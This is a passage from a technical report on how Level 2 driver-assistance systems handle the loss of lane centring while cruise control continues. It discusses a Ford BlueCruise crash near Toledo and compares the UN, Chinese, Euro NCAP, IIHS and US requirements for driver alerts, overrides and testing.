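In May 2025, a new Ford F-150 hit a guardrail and rolled onto its roof as a couple were leaving Interstate 75 near Toledo, Ohio. The husband was driving, and his wife, a Ford engineer, was his passenger. The Wall Street Journal reported both their account and Ford's.

| | Occupants' account | Ford's account of the vehicle data |
|---|---|---|
| BlueCruise | On; the driver tried to switch it off because the truck was drifting, but could not | Not active in the last 20 seconds |
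| Cruise control | Malfunctioned | Driver had switched it off before the impact; not active in the last 20 seconds |
| Pedals | Driver tapped the brake and the truck accelerated | Driver pressed the accelerator fully |

In the Toledo case, Ford's first report to NHTSA relayed the wife's claims, and the company told the agency about the data later. When searching crash reports for BlueCruise, it therefore helps to keep every version of a report, because the first may contain a witness's belief and the next may include data from the log. Federal data list 32 crashes since 2021 in which Ford's driving automation was suspected to be on, and the Toledo case shows that such a suspicion can come from a witness's account.

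The occupants' account resembles the exit-ramp failure discussed earlier, except that they say the truck accelerated after a tap on the brake. Braking normally switches ACC off, so this would require a fault as well as a mode transition. If Ford's data are right, both functions had been off for at least 20 seconds, so the truck was not in a partial mode.

Ford told the newspaper that any confusion was about the driver's use of the pedals, not BlueCruise or cruise control. The data as Ford describes them don't quite establish that. A driver who pressed the wrong pedal and felt the truck surge while he still thought cruise control was on would naturally conclude that it had malfunctioned. His mistakes about the pedal and the mode could have reinforced each other. Or he may have arrived at the cruise-control explanation only afterwards, when he contested a traffic ticket. He later paid a fine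 for a reduced charge.

The 20-second window may also be too short to check the wife's account. At 65 mph, a truck covers about 580 m in that time, so the drifting and the attempts to switch BlueCruise off could have come earlier. A longer log might show a press of the cancel button, the steering function stopping before the speed control, or neither. Ford has an interest in how people read its data, and the couple had an interest in blaming the truck. An independent investigator would ask for the brake switch, the accelerator position, the button presses and any acceleration commanded by cruise control, all timestamped by the same clock and going back at least to the first drift.

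## What regulations and safety ratings require

The main rules on driver assistance let cruise control continue after lane centring stops. They require the car to inform the driver, but leave most of the signal's design to the manufacturer. The most detailed rules are three United Nations regulations, which apply in Europe, Japan and many other countries. China has written its own standard, and the United States has no equivalent.

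### Which rule applies to which car

UN Regulation 79 covers steering equipment, including lane centring. Regulation 171 covers systems that assist with steering and speed together. Its original version took effect on 22 September 2024, according to *UN Regulation No 171* (2024) from UNECE, the UN commission that hosts negotiations on vehicle rules. Regulation 157 covers Level 3 lane keeping, in which UNECE says the activated system is "in primary control of the vehicle".

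Regulation 171 does not cover every Level 2 car. It excludes steering functions approved under Regulation 79, even if another system controls the speed at the same time, unless the manufacturer declares them part of a combined system. Two cars with ACC and lane centring can therefore seem identical to a driver even though only one manufacturer must have a strategy for mode awareness. The other car's lane centring only has to meet the steering rules. An assessor should start with the approval certificate to see which regulation applies.

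The certificate also shows which version of Regulation 171 applies. The 01 series of amendments became binding on 26 September 2025, according to the United Nations (2025). This series covers systems that start manoeuvres themselves or do not always ask the driver to hold the wheel, according to *UN R171* (2024), a page on the vehicle-regulation tracking website GlobalAutoRegs. A UN committee adopted a 02 series in June 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Highlights from WP.29 AC.1, AC.2 and AC.3 (June 2026)* (2026). The new series extends system-initiated manoeuvres to roads other than highways. Countries had six months to object to the 01 series, so on the same timetable the 02 series cannot become binding before December 2026.

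China's mandatory standard for combined driver assistance, GB 47955-2026, has final approval and takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Gasgoo's *China issues safety requirements for combined ADAS systems in intelligent connected vehicles* (2026). Regulators opened a draft for comment in September 2025, according to SESEC (2025), a European project that follows Chinese standards. The final standard covers single-lane, multi-lane and navigation-assisted systems, and Caixin's *China Sets Safety Requirements for Assisted Driving* (2026) lists human-machine interaction, data recording and user training among the standard's subjects. These topics are relevant, but an engineer needs the clauses for the particular system type to find out what a car must do when only its steering stops. Gasgoo reports that 70% of new passenger cars in China have combined driver assistance, so many cars will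 have to comply.

### Whether speed control may continue

According to the introduction to Regulation 171, a system temporarily drops from Level 2 to Level 1 when it provides only steering or only speed control. If a failure disables some features, the others may continue as long as they still meet the regulation. The car must then show the driver, in a way that is easy to understand, which features remain or are missing. The manufacturer must also describe which features can work independently, and the approval authority assesses that description.

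The rule is stricter when the driver switches the whole system off. The car may not then move automatically to any other system that continuously controls its steering or speed, so ACC cannot carry on. The driver's steering input has to override the steering assistance, but nothing requires it to end speed control, so the car may keep ACC on after the swerve around the tyre. A transition table for a car under this regulation should therefore list switching the system off and overriding the steering in separate rows, even if the driver had the same purpose in both.

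Regulation 157 has a similar rule for Level 3. When the driver takes over and the system deactivates, the car may not switch automatically to lane centring or any other function that continuously steers or controls the speed. A corrective steering function may reduce its support gradually, to help the driver get used to steering again, and emergency braking stays available. The BMW that van der Ploeg and colleagues tested went from Level 3 to manual control, which is consistent with this rule.

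This prevents an automatic drop from Level 3 to Level 2, which a driver could easily miss. However, it makes the change at takeover larger, and two of the drivers in Gothenburg had expected their car to return to Level 2. To compensate, Regulation 157 normally requires the car to give the driver at least ten seconds after a takeover request before it begins a manoeuvre to stop safely, except after a severe failure. Regulation 171 gives a Level 2 driver no comparable period when lane centring drops out.

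### The signal and its deadline

When a Level 2 system under Regulation 171 detects that it has passed one of its operating limits, it must go into stand-by and "immediately notify the driver". The affected feature must end its assistance in a controllable way, and the manufacturer must allow for the driver's reaction time. If the system detects that it is approaching a limit, it must inform the driver "with appropriate lead time". The regulation doesn't define either phrase in seconds.

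The regulation also does not require a sound. Messages must be timely and unambiguous and must encourage drivers to understand their tasks, but the manufacturer may use a visual, audible or haptic signal alone if the circumstances allow it. An approval authority could therefore accept a grey icon as the only signal, although drivers in the studies described earlier often missed visual signals.

Regulation 171 requires the car to indicate whether a feature is active or in stand-by. Stand-by includes a "passive" state, in which the feature could start, and an "inactive" state, in which something prevents it from starting. The car does not have to distinguish between them on the display. The hypothetical car's grey icon, which also covered "off", would be hard to reconcile with the requirement for unambiguous messages, but an authority would have to notice the ambiguity.

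A firmer rule applies if the car reaches a limit, the driver is not steering and a front tyre starts to cross a lane marking unintentionally. The system must then avoid a sudden loss of steering support and keep assisting as far as possible. It must also warn the driver with a light and either a sound or a vibration. Regulation 79 has a similar rule for lane centring and requires a light that shows whether the function is active or in stand-by.

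The continued steering matters more than the warning. Suppose the invented car stopped steering altogether on the 800 m bend and warned the driver only as it reached the line, after 1.3 s. With the reaction times of 1.18 to 1.74 s used earlier, the car would be 2.5 to 4.2 m over the line before the driver began to steer. Both the warning and the extra assistance may also fail when the markings disappear, because a car that cannot detect a line may not detect a tyre crossing it. Regulation 171 requires a separate lane departure warning or prevention system, but that system may depend on the same markings. The separate system is a better safeguard after a steering override, when the lines are usually still visible.

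Regulation 171 sets deadlines for warnings to inattentive drivers. Above 10 km/h, a driver with no hands on the wheel must get a visual request within five seconds, or within ten if the car can confirm that the driver is watching the road. A sound or vibration must follow within another ten seconds. A driver who looks away from the road, even at the instrument panel, must get a warning after five seconds and a stronger one within another three.

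These warnings can help prepare drivers for a transition, but they come too late to help a driver who misses it. If a driver of the hypothetical car let go of the wheel just as lane centring stopped, the car could leave its lane before the first request was due.

The regulation already describes a more suitable message, the "direct control alert", which tells the driver to resume steering, or both steering and speed control, immediately. It combines a visual warning with at least one other channel. But the car only has to give this alert near the end of the warning sequence for a driver who keeps looking away, up to 13 seconds after the driver's eyes left the road. Regulators could require the same alert whenever lane centring stops while the driver's hands are off the wheel. This would need little new text in the regulation and would not add alerts for attentive drivers.

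Further changes are due for a vote in November 2026. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171* (2026) summarises a proposal that would require a system to "leave active mode" when it passes a limit, whereas the original text requires it to go into stand-by. This appears to give manufacturers more freedom to switch lane centring off completely, so that the driver has to restart it. The same proposal would let cars in the 01 series withhold hands-on requests on "highway-like roads", provided that they issue one at least seven seconds before such a road ends. Seven seconds is much longer than the 2.4 s that hands-free drivers in the Cadillacs needed on average to resume steering, but this requirement would not help with worn markings.

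### What a steering input may cancel

Under Regulation 171, a driver must never need more than 50 N of force to override the steering, which is 9.5 Nm of torque on a wheel with a radius of 0.19 m. The limit protects a driver who has to take control quickly, but the override clause sets no minimum force. A system that cancels after "even a slight amount" of force, as Tesla's older manual describes, could satisfy the clause even though it is easy to cancel by accident.

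The system may also let the driver make small corrections, such as steering round a pothole. Cooperative steering is therefore allowed but not compulsory.

The rules for resuming assistance after a driver override differ between speed control and steering. Speed control must resume by itself after the driver presses the accelerator to go faster, but if the driver brakes harder than the system, it may resume only when the driver takes a separate action. The override clause has no such rule for steering, so the regulation allows lane centring to stay on throughout, resume once the driver stops steering, or remain off until the driver presses a button.

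One clause requires the manufacturer to keep the change controllable if the driver accelerates beyond the maximum speed at which the system may assist, for example by continuing steering assistance while the driver's hands are off the wheel. The same precaution would make sense when the system loses the lane markings, for as long as the car can estimate its path another way.

Two rating programmes put more pressure on manufacturers to keep lane centring available after a small correction. Euro NCAP, Europe's consumer safety programme, has graded assisted driving separately from crash protection since 2020. It gives credit for a clear display of the system's status and for steering assistance that works with the driver. Its testers steer as if to avoid a pothole to see whether the system resists them or drops out. A car that cancels lane centring at that point can still be sold, but it scores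 lower.

IIHS introduced ratings for the safeguards in partial automation in March 2024. Its criteria favour lane centring that shares the steering with the driver over lane centring that switches off whenever the driver adjusts the wheel. Of the first 14 systems, IIHS rated one acceptable, two marginal and 11 poor. The ratings also cover driver monitoring, emergency procedures and other safeguards, so a poor rating does not show that a system handles overrides badly. Ratings that favour shared steering can reduce transitions caused by small steering corrections, but shared steering does not help a driver whose car can no longer detect the lane.

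### How authorities test the requirements

For Regulation 171, the approval authority audits the manufacturer's documents and carries out or witnesses physical tests. The authority and the manufacturer agree on the test scenarios. Each requirement on the authority's list, which includes driver information, steering overrides and what happens when the system reaches a limit, needs at least one test on a track or public road. If they choose a fog test for the operating limits, they may check worn lane markings only on paper or in a simulation. An assessor who wants to know how a car loses its lane should therefore ask which limits the authority tested physically.

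One compulsory test comes close to testing a partial transition. The car takes a bend at constant speed with nobody applying force to the wheel. The first part of the test requires 80 to 90% of the manufacturer's declared maximum sideways acceleration, and the second requires more than 0.3 m/s² above that maximum. For a declared maximum of 3 m/s² and a bend of 400 m radius, the first part would be run at about 112 to 118 km/h and the second above 131 km/h. The second part exposes any abrupt loss of steering at the limit. Further tests vary the lane boundaries and can include a road with only one marking, if the system works there.

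The regulation's weakness is its handling of mode awareness. It requires a strategy to ensure mode awareness, but the manufacturer demonstrates this by meeting the clauses on driver information, disengagement and warnings. The physical tests have no pass mark for the share of ordinary drivers who notice a transition. An engineer who knows exactly when the icon will turn grey can confirm that it does, but this doesn't show whether a driver watching a lorry would notice. A manufacturer could add the kind of driver study described earlier to its documents, and an authority could ask for one.

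Manufacturers must report to the authority each year how often the system or its features deactivated by themselves because of a failure, an operating limit or another cause, along with the hours or distance driven. These reports may eventually provide a rate for transitions started by the system, which most of the crash evidence lacks. But the required categories do not separate a loss of lane centring from a loss of the whole system, and they leave out accidental steering overrides.

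Manufacturers must also report any crash they learn of that involved an airbag deployment or an injury needing medical help, if the system or one of its features was "on" in the five seconds before the crash. "On" includes stand-by, so a crash would still count if the car had lost lane centring but kept a feature on. This prevents such crashes from being filed under manual driving, at least when cases are collected.

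### The gap in US rules

The United States does not apply the UN regulations. In March 2026 the NTSB published its findings on two fatal crashes in early 2024, in San Antonio and Philadelphia, in which a Ford with its BlueCruise system on hit a stationary vehicle on a highway. A mode transition did not cause either crash. The Board found no federal performance standards for systems like BlueCruise and no federal requirement to record their data in a crash.

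Both gaps apply equally to partial transitions. No federal standard specifies whether a car that stops steering must chime or may keep its speed. After a crash, investigators depend on whatever data the manufacturer chose to store. NHTSA can still act when it believes a design is defective, as it did before the Tesla recall, but by then the cars are on the road. The barrier crash described earlier showed that a recording rule would help only if it covered each function separately.

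### One case under each instrument

The table shows how the requirements apply to a Level 2 car that loses lane centring while ACC continues. The row for Regulation 157 shows the nearest Level 3 case, in which the driver takes over and might expect some assistance to stay on.

| Instrument | Must the driver be told? | Signal and timing | May ACC continue? | How it is checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
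| UN Regulation 79 | Yes | Light for active or stand-by; sound or vibration as well if a tyre crosses the line at the system's limit | Outside its scope | Tests of lane keeping and override force |
| UN Regulation 171, markings lost | Yes | "Immediately"; the manufacturer chooses the channel | Yes | Audit, with track or road tests of selected limits |
| UN Regulation 171, driver steers | Yes, if the feature's status changes | Timely; the manufacturer chooses the channel | Yes | Audit, with a track or road test of the override |
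| UN Regulation 157, after a takeover | Yes | Takeover request, normally at least ten seconds before a stopping manoeuvre | No | Audit, track tests and road tests |
| China's GB 47955-2026, from January 2027 | Depends on its clauses on human-machine interaction | Depends on the same clauses | Depends on the clauses for the system type | Depends on its test clauses |
| Euro NCAP | Affects the score | Credit for a clear status display | Yes | Inspection and a steering test |
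| IIHS | Not the subject of the steering criterion | None set by that criterion | Yes, but the car loses credit if small corrections cancel lane centring | Driving tests |
| US federal standards | No | None | Yes | No test |

A manufacturer that designs to the strictest applicable entry in each column must still decide how many seconds "immediately" allows. The calculated time to the lane line is a better basis for that decision than any figure in the regulations.

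### Whether to prescribe one transition logic

Regulation 171 itself contains some of the best arguments for a common logic. Its introduction states that drivers need to know how to use these systems, and suggests a uniform standard for modes, ways of overriding, messages and signals, so that every driver could prepare to use cars from different manufacturers. The split in drivers' expectations that Kim and colleagues found also supports a common logic, since no manufacturer can remove that split alone. A common rule would also simplify driver training and leave investigators with fewer combinations of brand, software and settings to reconstruct.

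The regulation nevertheless aims, with good reason, to be technologically neutral. A car with a detailed map and a camera facing the driver can keep steering for several seconds after the markings disappear, while a simpler car may have nothing to steer by. A single rule for both would either require equipment that the simpler car lacks or restrict what the better-equipped one can do.

Manufacturers have also said that a sequence required by Regulation 79 confused drivers. A driver could switch on lane centring and the lane-change function together, but on a road where lane changes were not allowed, only lane centring started. Once the car reached a suitable road, the driver had to operate the control again. This second action was described as confusing in a proposal on GlobalAutoRegs, which also argued that it discouraged most drivers from using the function. According to GlobalAutoRegs'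 *UN R79* (2022), the industry bodies CLEPA and OICA proposed in 2022 that the lane-change function could go to stand-by automatically. They had a commercial interest in more drivers using it, and the second press at least made drivers aware that something had changed. Still, the case shows that a safety rule can add a step drivers do not expect, and that correcting this can take a long time once the step is in a regulation.

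Regulators disagree about the evidence too. When GRVA, the UN working party on automated vehicles, discussed the 02 series in January 2026, China's representative asked whether anyone had evaluated the safety of the earlier versions, and Norway's raised a similar question. The chair of the drafting group replied that each series added new uses rather than correcting safety deficiencies, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADAS task force status report to GRVA* (2026). Norway's representative also worried that more hands-free driving and system-initiated manoeuvres would bring assisted driving too close to automated driving. The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a campaign group, called the technology risky in *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules* (2026). Hands-free driving makes the question of a common logic more urgent, because a driver with no hands on the wheel has more to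 do when the assisted steering stops.

The evidence does not yet justify a universal rule on whether ACC should continue, because both designs have drawbacks and the studies described earlier do not compare their crash rates. The case is stronger for requiring a plain instruction to steer, a warning through a second channel when the driver's hands are off the wheel, and one rule for how lane centring returns after a steering input. Manufacturers could meet those requirements with different sensors and approaches to speed control. Regulators would also need a test with ordinary drivers, because standardising a signal does not ensure that drivers notice it.
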